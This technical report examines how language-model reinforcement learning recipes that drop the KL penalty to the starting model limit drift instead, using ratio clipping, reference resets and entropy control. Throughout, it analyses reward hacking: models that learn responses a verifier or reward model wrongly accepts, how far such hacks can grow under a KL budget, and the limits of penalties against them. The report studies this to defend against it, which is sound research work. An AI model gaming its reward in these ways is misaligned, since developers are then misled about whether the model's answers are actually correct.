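# Substitutes for an explicit KL penalty in language-model reinforcement learning: clipping, reference resets and entropy control

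## The training loop and the distances measured in it

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters to make well-graded answers more likely. This stage follows pretraining on large collections of text and, usually, some fine-tuning on worked examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train the first chat assistants, the grades come from a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. For reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1, the grades come mostly from a verifier, a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known one or runs code against tests.

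The score is a proxy for the quality developers want, the true reward, whatever method produces it. Training can raise the proxy reward while the true reward falls, a failure called reward hacking. RLHF systems guarded against this with a penalty on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution of answers has moved from that of a fixed earlier model. Many reasoning recipes since 2025 omit the penalty. They instead limit how much each batch of data can change the model (ratio clipping), loosen that limit for increases in probability, replace the fixed model from time to time, or keep the model's output varied. Whether any of these methods can replace the penalty depends on which distance it limits and which model that distance is measured from.

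### One step of training

Each training step starts with a batch of prompts, such as competition mathematics problems. The model writes several responses to each prompt, one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, sampling each token according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens. The model, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, is called a policy. The verifier or reward model then gives each response a numerical score.

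The aim is to raise the expected reward, which is the sum over all possible responses of probability times reward. Nobody can enumerate that sum. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard way round the problem. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the expected reward J turns into an average that sampled responses can estimate:

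$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y a response, R its reward and θ the model's parameters. The update pushes up the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward.

Raw rewards make this estimate noisy. Subtracting a baseline, roughly the reward that the model typically earns on that prompt, cuts the noise and leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to one and a constant reward therefore pushes in no direction on average. What is left after the subtraction is the advantage: how much better a response did than usual. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard RLHF algorithm, estimates the baseline with another trained network, the critic. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops the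 critic and compares each response with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If one of four responses to a problem is correct, with reward 1, and the other three are wrong, with reward 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct response therefore has an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in a response shares that response's advantage. If all four responses are correct, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

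### Four versions of the model

This report refers to four versions of the model. The starting model is the fixed pretrained or fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning begins. The current policy is the model being trained, and it changes at every gradient update. The behaviour policy is the recent copy that generated the batch now in use. The reference model is a frozen copy, and a KL penalty measures the current policy's distance from it. The reference model is usually the starting model, though some recipes replace it during the run.

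*DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, samples 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, then makes 16 gradient updates on that batch before sampling again. The timeline below follows this schedule but adds a reference model, which DAPO does not use. M followed by a number stands for the parameters after that many updates.

| Moment | Starting model | Reference model | Behaviour policy | Current policy |
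|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch sampled | M0 | M0 | M0 | M0 |
| After update 1 | M0 | M0 | M0 | M1 |
| After update 16, first batch used up | M0 | M0 | M0 | M16 |
| Second batch sampled | M0 | M0 | M16 | M16 |
| Batch 101 sampled | M0 | M0 | M1600 | M1600 |
| Batch 101 sampled, with a reference reset at that point | M0 | M1600 | M1600 | M1600 |

In practice, sampling and training can run at the same time, as they did in the runs on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super model described in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026). A group of responses in those runs could begin on parameters a few versions old, with caps on this staleness ranging from two to eight versions. Even under identical parameters, sampling and training can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, because they usually run on different software. *Olmo 3* (2025), the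 report on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, describes a correction that reweights each token by the ratio between the two probabilities, up to a cap.

Ratio clipping measures distance from the behaviour policy, while a KL penalty normally measures it from the starting model. Every recipe without the penalty therefore raises the question of whether limiting distance from the behaviour policy also limits distance from the starting model. There is some reason to doubt that it does, since the behaviour policy is updated to match the current policy at each new batch, which resets the measured distance to zero. Even so, the policy might stay close to the starting model because successive updates cancel out, or because there is no more reward to gain before it has moved far.

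### The measures, on three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, and the model writes just one of them.

| | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| Behaviour policy | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Current policy | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

KL divergence is the average log ratio between the probabilities that two models give to responses sampled from the first:

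$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

Suppose the starting model, which serves as the reference, gives three possible responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the current policy gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The KL divergence of the current policy from the starting model is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or 0.085 nats. Swapping the two models gives 0.092 nats. Training penalties use the first order, which gives the most weight to responses that the current policy favours and the reference model does not.

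Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. Here that is half of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.20. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities the two models assign to any event, and in this example the probability of token A differs by that amount.

The current policy is much closer to the behaviour policy than to the starting model, with a KL divergence of 0.004 nats and a total variation of 0.04. The probability ratios, each the current policy's probability of a token divided by the behaviour policy's, are 1.06, 0.91 and 0.83, which are within the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. If the ratios were computed against the starting model instead, they would be 1.40, 0.67 and 0.50, and all three would fall outside that range.

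Entropy, −Σ π(y) log π(y), measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when a single token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, 1.10 nats for three tokens, when all are equally likely. Because it depends only on the current policy, it can stay the same while the policy moves away from the starting model. For example, swapping the starting model's probabilities for A and C leaves the entropy at 1.03 nats, but the new policy has a KL divergence of 0.27 nats and a total variation distance of 0.30 from the starting model.

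Real responses run to thousands of tokens. Their KL divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so it helps to know whether a reported figure is per token or per response. Trainers have to estimate it from samples. The simplest estimate is the log ratio for the sampled response, but a single estimate can be negative, as it is for token C, where ln(0.1/0.2) is −0.69. GRPO implementations commonly use ρ/π − log(ρ/π) − 1, where π is the current policy's probability and ρ is the reference model's. This estimate is never negative. It gives 0.05, 0.09 and 0.31 for the three tokens, and their average, weighted by how often the current policy writes each token, is again 0.085.

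### The GRPO objective and its two safeguards

Once a batch serves for more than one update, the samples no longer come from the model in training. GRPO, like PPO, corrects for this by weighting each token's advantage by its probability ratio. The correction is reliable only while the two policies stay close, within what is called the trust region. Hence the clip. In the form that Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, gives, the trainer computes the following quantity for every token, averages it within each response and then across the group, and maximises the result:

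$$\min\big( r_{i,t} A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i \big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here r is the probability ratio of token t in response i, A is that response's advantage, and the KL term compares the current policy with the reference model. The clip stops rewarding a token's movement once its ratio has passed 1 − ε or 1 + ε in the direction that the advantage favours. The KL term penalises divergence from the reference model by β per nat. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) separates the two by letting ε go to infinity, which removes the clip but leaves the KL term to keep the policy near the reference model.

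Recipes for training reasoning models have instead set β, the KL coefficient, to zero. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the objective then depends only on the expected reward and makes no reference to the base model. The base model still matters as the starting point of the run, but no term pulls the policy back toward it.

Reports differ in where they apply the KL penalty and which model they measure it from, which can mislead a reader who compares them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that PPO-style RLHF subtracts the penalty from the reward before computing advantages, whereas GRPO adds it directly to the loss. The GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) measures KL from the snapshot that generated the batch rather than from the starting model, with a coefficient of 0.04. Removing that term made the baseline collapse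 when reward came only at the end of a task, with errors rising as training went on. This is decent evidence that a KL term can steady repeated updates on one batch, but it doesn't show whether a penalty for moving away from the starting model helps, because those runs began from scratch and had no earlier model to preserve.

### Why reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

RLHF adopted the KL penalty because reward models make mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy trained only to maximise a learned reward may exploit those mistakes, and that keeping it near a fine-tuned model limits how far it can do so. In *Lecture 10* of his post-training course, Lambert recalls that the first RLHF work on language models chose a target KL and let a controller adjust the penalty coefficient β, by at most 2% per step, until the run was near the target. Runs with different random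 seeds then reached about the same divergence. Later recipes used a small fixed β, and many reasoning recipes then dropped the penalty.

The most common argument for dropping the KL penalty is that a reasoning model has to change a great deal. A base model that answers in a few lines must learn to write thousands of tokens, with checks and second attempts. *DAPO* justifies removing the penalty only on the grounds that the distribution can move far from the initial model in such training, which makes the restriction unnecessary. This justification is weak because some of that movement may be unwanted, and the paper's step-by-step accounting of accuracy gains does not include removing the KL term. The Open-Reasoner-Zero project, which trained directly from a base model, did compare training with and without KL terms. Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research*, a newsletter review of the early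 papers, quotes the team's finding that training was most stable and final performance best with every KL term removed. The review accepts this for base models but suggests that a penalty could still help when the run starts from a model already tuned to follow instructions.

Longer responses sharpen the conflict because divergence adds up over tokens. A shift of 0.085 nats per token, as in the example above, comes to 85 nats over a response of 1,000 tokens. With β = 0.05, the penalty subtracted from the reward is about 4.3, while the reward for a correct answer is 1. These figures are too high for real text, where many tokens are nearly determined by context and would shift much less.

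*GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large Chinese open-weight model, states that its team removed the KL penalty to speed up improvement, but gives no figure for the gain. Lambert describes a more informative test from TMax, a recipe he helped develop for agents that work in a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team settled on β = 0 because they judged the loss of reward too great. A larger β is not always worse, however. Lian, who trained models on an arithmetic game, found that accuracy went up and down as β increased.

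The simplest reason to leave out the KL penalty is that a separate reference model requires a second set of weights in memory and an extra pass over every sampled response. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics questions, was trained without a reference model because the two models together did not fit on the two H100 processors used. Memory is less of a concern when training changes only an adapter, a small set of added weights, because switching the adapter off recovers the starting model without a second copy. Mehta and Chen trained such adapters and still left out the penalty.

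Researchers have dropped the KL penalty even for rewards that the argument for dropping it doesn't cover. The argument is that verifiers are hard to fool, so with no reward model to exploit, the original reason for the penalty seems to disappear. *Olmo 3* reports that removing the KL loss led to neither over-optimisation nor instability, but the training data for its reasoning model includes about 21,000 chat prompts, a fifth of the total, for which another language model judges the response. Four of the five datasets that Mehta and Chen used also rely on a language-model judge.

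### The recipes side by side

*GLM-4.5* (2025), the report on GLM-5's predecessor, belongs with the recipes above. The table gives the lower and upper clip bounds as distances from a ratio of 1.

| Recipe | KL coefficient | Clip bounds | Entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO*, March 2025 | 0 | 0.2 below, 0.28 above | none |
| *GLM-4.5*, August 2025, reasoning stage | 0 | unspecified | unspecified; adjusts sampling temperature |
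| *Olmo 3*, December 2025 | 0 | slightly wider above than below | none |
| *GLM-5*, February 2026, reasoning stage | 0 | 0.2 below, 0.28 above | none |
| *Aryabhata 2*, May 2026 | 0, no reference model | asymmetric, as in DAPO | unspecified |
| Kimi K3, 2026, according to Lambert | 0, no reference model | masks tokens outside an interval of log ratios | unspecified |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super runs of Mehta and Chen, November 2026 | 0 | caps the ratio's weight at 4, with no effective lower bound | none |

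The zeros in the KL column all mean the same thing, but the clip bounds are harder to compare. The reasoning stage of *GLM-5* trained entirely on-policy, using samples from the current model, so the ratio is 1 when the trainer computes the gradient and the bounds of 0.2 and 0.28 clip almost nothing. The trainer limits updates more by discarding any token whose probabilities under the training and sampling software differ by more than a factor of two. The report calls this factor β, but it is not a KL coefficient. Mehta and Chen used CISPO, a loss that caps the ratio as a weight on the gradient and lets every token keep contributing, so their cap of 4 is not simply a looser version of *GLM-5*'s upper limit of 1.28.

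*GLM-4.5* controls output variety through the sampling temperature instead of the loss. When average reward levels off, the team raises the temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities, to the highest value that reduces validation performance by no more than 1%.

NVIDIA's 2025 prolonged-training recipe is the main exception to the pattern, because it kept a KL penalty and periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy.

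By 2026, researchers were worried about distance again, but this time from the sampler, the model that generates the training data, rather than from the starting model. Lambert attributes the change to agents that use tools over twenty or more turns, sampling that runs ahead of training, and mismatched software, all of which pull the current policy away from the sampler. In TMax, instability grew beyond ten turns and was absent below five. The newer remedies therefore mask or reweight tokens according to their distance from the sampler. Teams now plot the distance from the starting model. *Olmo 3* includes such a plot for its smaller reasoning model, which was trained without the penalty, and the KL divergence from the reference climbs gradually as the reward rises.

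## What a KL penalty to the starting model guarantees

The KL plot in *Olmo 3* shows drift but does not limit it, whereas a KL penalty limits drift in two ways. It changes which policy is best, so the starting model's probabilities still influence the policy at the end of training, and it caps how far the policy can move during training. Both effects depend on the coefficient β, but at small β the cap is so loose that the two effects need separate treatment.

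### The best policy under the penalty

Take a single prompt, and let ρ(y) be the probability that the starting model, used as the reference, gives to response y. The penalised objective is

$$G(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y) R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

The probabilities have to sum to one. Attaching a Lagrange multiplier λ to that constraint and setting the derivative for each π(y) to zero gives R(y) − β ln(π(y)/ρ(y)) − β − λ = 0. Solving for π(y) gives the optimum:

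$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\rho(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \rho(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the same method and calls the result an exponential tilting of the original distribution. Rewriting the objective in terms of π* gives G(π) = β ln Z − β D_KL(π‖π*). The only maximum is therefore π*, and any other policy scores lower by β for each nat of divergence from it.

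In the three-token example, A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Suppose the reward is 1 for C and 0 for the others. With β = 0.5, the weight on C grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the optimal probabilities are 0.22, 0.13 and 0.65. With β = 0.1, the optimal probability of C is above 99.9%. In both cases A and B keep their original ratio of five to three.

The formula multiplies ρ(y), so a response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models give every token some positive probability, so in practice the penalty limits unlikely responses rather than ruling them out. With rewards between 0 and 1, the probability of one response relative to another can grow by a factor of at most e^{1/β}, which is about 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

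The formula is more useful when the reward comes from a verifier. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) considers a verifier that gives 1 or 0, accepts every correct response and also accepts some incorrect ones, called hacks. Suppose the starting model answers a prompt correctly with probability 0.499, hacks with probability 0.001 and writes a rejected response with probability 0.5. All accepted responses earn the same reward, so the tilt multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and hacks remain one in 500 accepted responses. Even if the optimal model always passes the verifier, it hacks with probability only 0.002, and its KL divergence from the starting model is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

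Without the penalty, a policy that always hacks and one that always answers correctly tie with an expected reward of 1, and the training dynamics determine where a run ends up. The smallest example that Moya and colleagues work through has one correct response, one hack and one rejected response, each with its own adjustable score. Gradient ascent on the reward widens the lead of the correct response or the hack, whichever is already more probable. This favours the correct response if it starts ahead, but if the hack gets ahead for any reason, its lead keeps growing.

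The tie-break helps only if the starting model sometimes answers correctly. On a prompt where it never does, hacks are the only source of reward, and the optimal policy multiplies their odds by e^{1/β}. A hack with a reference probability of 0.001 then reaches 0.7% at β = 0.5 but 96% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, a reference probability of about 0.000045 is enough to bring a hack to 50%. At β = 0.001, a hack that the starting model would produce once in a billion attempts becomes almost certain. A small coefficient therefore gives almost no protection against hacks on prompts that the starting model never solves.

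### A ceiling on drift during training

A run may stop long before it reaches the optimum, so it also matters how far the policy can stray in the meantime. Moya and colleagues derive a limit in an appendix. Let J be the probability that the verifier accepts a response and K the KL divergence from the reference, both averaged over prompts. Under exact gradient flow, in which the parameters move continuously along the true gradient, the penalised objective J − βK can never fall. Any increase in βK therefore needs at least as large an increase in J:

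$$K(t) \le K(0) + \frac{J(t) - J(0)}{\beta} \le K(0) + \frac{1 - J(0)}{\beta}$$

K(0) is zero if training starts at the reference. The table gives the ceiling for an initial reward of 0.5, and the last column shows that ceiling divided evenly over a response of 1,000 tokens.

| β | Ceiling per response (nats) | Ceiling per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 5,000 | 5 |

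At 5 nats per token, a typical token would be about 150 times as probable under the current policy as under the starting model, so a limit that high rules out very little. The limit is lower for a run that gains less reward. If the reward rises only from 0.5 to 0.7, the limit at β = 0.1 is 2 nats instead of 5.

The ceiling is a worst case, and the optimum lies far below it. In the running example, the optimum's KL divergence from the starting model is less than 0.7 nats at every β, because moving further away earns no more reward. With β = 0.001, most of the protection against drift therefore has to come from the penalty's pull towards that optimum. This pull is proportional to β, so a weak penalty may need many updates to correct drift that the reward gradient produced quickly.

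Real training also departs from exact gradient flow. Moya and colleagues list finite steps, adaptive optimisers such as Adam and gradient clipping among the differences, and any of them can let the penalised objective fall temporarily. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the balance between reward and penalty from prompt to prompt. The ceiling is therefore best treated as a rough guide to how large the KL can get. The controller in early RLHF set the KL budget more directly by adjusting β.

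### How far a hack can grow on a given budget

If the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model is at most K nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance between their output distributions to √(K/2). The probability of a reward hack can therefore change by at most that amount. The limit is 0.22 when K is 0.1 and 0.71 when K is 1. When K is 2 or more, the limit is at least 1, so it no longer restricts the change.

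Pinsker's inequality is therefore of little use at any coefficient that lets the model learn. For it to guarantee that the probability of a hack changes by at most 0.1, the ceiling on K must be 0.02 nats, which requires β = 25 when the initial reward is 0.5. If the verifier initially accepts half the responses to a prompt, the optimal policy at β = 25 raises the acceptance rate only from 0.50 to 0.51.

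A sharper bound uses the fact that hacks are rare in the starting model. Sorting responses into hacks and everything else cannot increase the KL divergence, so if hacks have probability h₀ under the reference and h under the current policy, then

$$h \ln \frac{h}{h_0} + (1-h) \ln \frac{1-h}{1-h_0} \le K$$

The largest h that satisfies this inequality is the most hacking that the budget permits.

| KL budget (nats) | Pinsker limit on the change | Largest hack probability, starting from 0.001 | Largest hack probability, starting from 0.000001 |
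|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 22% | 9.5% |
| 5 | none | 80% | 41% |
| 6.9 | none | 100% | 55% |
| 13.8 | none | 100% | 100% |

The KL needed to make a hack certain grows only logarithmically with the hack's rarity under the starting model, so a hack that is a thousand times rarer needs just 6.9 more nats. A KL of 5 nats, the ceiling at β = 0.1, is enough for a hack to rise from one response in a thousand to four in five. Long reasoning responses easily diverge by more than that for harmless reasons such as a change of style, so a measured KL of 50 nats is almost no help in judging whether the model has started to hack.

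A KL penalty is good at suppressing gibberish that a reward model scores highly. Kwa and colleagues ran a gradient-guided search for such token sequences. The highest-scoring one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2-chat, their starting model. Writing it just 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats to the KL divergence and, by their scores, raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Hacks that read like ordinary text add much less divergence, because the amount depends on the combined probability of every wording that would fool the verifier, and that total can be large even if each wording is rare.

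The KL is also averaged over prompts, so it can be small even when the model has moved far from the starting model on a few of them. An average of 1 nat can mean 100 nats on one prompt in a hundred and none on the rest. If the verifier is weak only on that prompt, the model can exploit the verifier in every response to it while the reported KL looks modest.

### Staying close does not make a verifier unhackable

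*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives reason to doubt that staying close enough to the starting model can prevent a rise in the proxy reward from coming with a fall in the true reward. It calls a proxy and a true reward hackable on a set of policies if they rank some two policies in the set in opposite orders. Its main theorem covers any set that contains an open set, that is, some policy together with every sufficiently small change to it. On such a set, a pair of rewards is hackable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them is constant. The theorem still applies when the set is restricted to policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or to nearly deterministic policies.

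The theorem still applies inside a KL ball, the set of all policies within a fixed divergence of the starting model. The starting model gives every token positive probability, so the divergence changes smoothly around it, and any sufficiently small change to the model stays inside the ball. The size of the ball makes no difference because expected reward is linear in how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action, and two linear functions that rank policies the same way in a small region rank them the same way everywhere.

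In the running example, a tiny change in the policy can raise the verifier's reward while lowering true correctness. If the hack probability rises from 0.001 to 0.003, and the probabilities of correct and rejected responses each fall by 0.001, the reward rises by 0.001 and true correctness falls by 0.001. The KL divergence is 0.0013 nats.

The loss in that example is also tiny, and the ball limits how large such a loss can be. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, its expected value can fall by at most √(K/2) within a budget of K nats. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is strict because it ignores the size of the loss, and they stress that a hackable pair need not lead to hacking in practice. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are possible contexts, so the policies it can represent form a thin surface within the ball. That surface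 contains no open set, so the theorem doesn't settle what happens on it.

Developers usually care about a narrower comparison, between the model before and after training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the same definition to just two policies, the reference and the policy that is optimal for the proxy. A proxy is then unhackable on that pair as long as it and the true reward don't rank the two policies in opposite orders. An imperfect verifier can pass this test even though it would fail on the whole ball.

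### When reward errors have heavy tails

KL regularisation can fail much more badly if the reward has no upper limit. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a threshold falls more slowly than any exponential as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. They treat the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. If only the error is heavy-tailed, such a policy may have no more true utility than the starting model, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

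The construction moves a little probability onto responses with extremely high rewards. Suppose a response from the starting model scores above t with probability 1/t³. Moving 1% of the probability to responses that score above 1,000 raises the average reward by at least 10 and the KL divergence by 0.15 nats. Moving only 0.001% to responses that score above a million also raises the average reward by at least 10, but raises the KL divergence by 0.0003 nats. With a light tail such as e^{−t}, either change would raise the KL divergence by about 10 nats, because extreme rewards are much rarer.

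This result doesn't apply to a verifier that gives 0 or 1, because its average reward can never exceed 1. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. Ordinary hacking is still possible, since a policy that hacks the verifier on every prompt gets an average reward of 1, which is within the bound. Kwa and colleagues also prove a more encouraging theorem, in which weakening the penalty lets true utility grow without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper bound. A verifier violates the last two conditions. Its error is 1 only when the response is wrong, so error depends on correctness, and correctness can't exceed 1.

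The heavy-tail problem matters more for reward models with unbounded scores, but there is little evidence that it occurs there. When Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the Starling 7B reward model, the distribution of rewards looked roughly normal. They suspect that dependence between error and utility, rather than heavy tails, caused the over-optimisation seen in earlier RLHF experiments. Their theorem shows only that bad low-KL policies exist, and whether training finds one depends on the training dynamics.

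### Why chi-squared divergence protects better

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a response that has become a thousand times as likely adds only 6.9 to the average whenever the model writes it. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, minus one:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \rho) = \sum_y \pi(y) \left( \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)} - 1 \right)$$

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show that this divergence supports a guarantee about the true reward. Suppose that, on the starting model's own behaviour, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r, and measure each reward in units of its standard deviation there. Then

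$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left( \text{gain in proxy reward} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2} \right)$$

In the running example, two policies can both pass the verifier every time and still differ in how often they hack. One keeps the starting model's proportions, with 99.8% correct responses and 0.2% hacks, while the other has 78% correct responses and 22% hacks.

| Policy | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Guaranteed gain in correctness | Actual gain |
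|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% hacks | 0.69 | 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 22% hacks | 1.54 | 48.6 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Under KL, the policy with more hacks is about twice as far from the starting model as the other policy. Under chi-squared it is nearly 50 times as far, so a chi-squared penalty distinguishes the two policies much more sharply. The guarantee is also close to the true value in both rows.

The correlation r can be calculated as 0.998 here only because the example specifies which responses are correct. In practice, a developer can estimate r only by checking a sample of the starting model's answers. The regularisation strength depends on this estimate. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, gives the strength as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). The guarantee may also be uninformative, because Laidlaw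 and colleagues prove that in some environments no policy can bring the right-hand side above zero, even when better policies exist.

In their RLHF experiment, the chi-squared penalty had a smaller advantage over the KL penalty than the arithmetic suggests. They trained the policy on a small reward model and treated a larger one as the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without regularisation cut that to 9.16. The best KL penalty reached 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94. The gap of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation across the KL runs, 0.27, so most of the benefit came from having a penalty at all.

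For agents, what the penalty compares may matter more than which divergence it uses. Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish a penalty on how a policy acts in each situation from a penalty on which situations it reaches. The two are equivalent for a single response to a prompt, but they differ over many steps because a small change in action can lead to very different situations. In a simulator of insulin dosing, training with the best action-based KL penalty produced a slightly worse policy than the starting one, while a chi-squared penalty on the situations and actions reached cut the loss by about a third. A language model that uses tools over dozens of turns is closer to the insulin case than to the single-response case.

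### What no penalty can learn from the verifier

Moya and colleagues use the term selective control for making hacks less likely without making correct answers less likely. Their Proposition 4.3 shows that no addition to the training update can guarantee selective control if the training record has no information about correctness beyond the verifier's labels. This holds even if the addition uses the complete record, including every prompt, response, reward, probability and gradient, so it applies to every penalty discussed so far.

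To prove this, suppose the accepted responses to a prompt fall into two groups, P and Q. In the first case P is correct and Q is a hack, and in the second the reverse is true. The verifier accepts both groups in both cases, so the training record is identical and any controller makes the same update. Selective control would require that update to make Q less likely without making P less likely in the first case, and to do the opposite in the second, which no single update can do.

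A KL penalty depends only on the current policy and the reference model, so it limits how far the policy moves from the reference whether or not the move is an improvement. If training has made the model more accurate than the starting model, the penalty pulls it back towards the starting model's error rate.

The proposition concerns guarantees that hold for every possible labelling, including ones in which most of the starting model's accepted answers are hacks. A penalty can still work well on an actual task, but this depends on hacks being rarer than correct answers in the starting model, which the mathematics does not establish. That assumption seems reasonable for a model trained on human-written solutions, and less so for one whose fine-tuning data already contained answers that game the tests.

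Developers who use a reward model have a further reason to keep the policy close to the starting model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers train a reward model on comparisons between the initial model's responses, so its scores are most reliable near that model. A test suite has no such training distribution, and its gaps are the same however far the policy moves from the starting model. To get past the limit in Proposition 4.3, a developer needs outside evidence about correctness, such as audits of some accepted responses.

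### Four properties to look for in a substitute

A KL penalty to the starting model, M0, has four properties, and a substitute may have only some of them.

| Property | How the KL penalty provides it | What to check in a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed anchor | It measures distance from M0 throughout the run | Whether the model at the other end of the distance changes during training |
| Restoring pull | Its gradient pushes a policy that has moved away back towards M0, even when every response earns the same reward | Whether anything reverses drift, or the method only slows it |
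| Cumulative bound | Under exact gradient flow, total divergence stays below (1 − initial reward)/β | Whether total drift has a limit that does not grow with the number of updates |
| Memory of what M0 found improbable | At the optimum, equally rewarded responses keep M0's proportions, and no relative probability grows by more than e^{1/β} | Whether a hack that was rare in M0 still costs more than a common correct answer after training has made the hack frequent |

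The value of β matters as much as the presence of the penalty. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.0001 keeps M0 as the fixed reference model, but makes the pull toward it a thousand times weaker and the upper bound on KL a thousand times higher. A developer who trains without a penalty and stops the run when the measured KL from M0 reaches 5 nats also has a fixed reference and a firm bound on total drift, but nothing pulls the policy back toward M0 before the run stops.

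## What ratio clipping limits within one batch

Ratio clipping has a narrower purpose than a KL penalty to the starting model, M0. It keeps a batch of samples useful for training after the model that generated them has begun to change. The mathematics behind it concerns the accuracy of an estimate and does not involve M0.

### The estimate that a trust region protects

Suppose the behaviour policy μ has written a batch, and the trainer needs to know how much reward a changed policy π would earn without sampling again. It could weight each response by the probability that π gives it divided by the probability that μ gave it. That weight is the product of the ratios of all the response's tokens, and over a long response it becomes wildly unstable. A thousand tokens with a ratio of 1.01 each give a weight of about 21,000. Trainers therefore use a simpler estimate, the surrogate, which adds up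 the changes in the ratios instead of multiplying the ratios:

$$L_\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\Big[ R(y) \sum_t (r_t - 1) \Big]$$

The surrogate is accurate only while the two policies are very close. If two tokens each have a ratio of 1.01, their deviations from 1 sum to 0.02, and the exact change in weight is 0.0201. For a thousand such tokens, the sum is 10, but the exact change is about 21,000.

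Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, rests on a bound for this error. In its original setting, a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks later rewards, and the true improvement is at least the surrogate's prediction minus

$$\frac{2\xi\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, D_{\max}^2$$

where ξ is the largest absolute advantage and D_max is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any situation. Language-model training has no discount, so γ is 1 and the subtracted term is infinite. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive two replacements for responses of at most T tokens:

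$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \ge L_\mu(\pi) - 2\xi T(T-1)\, D_{\max}^2$$

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \ge L_\mu(\pi) - 4\xi \bar{D}$$

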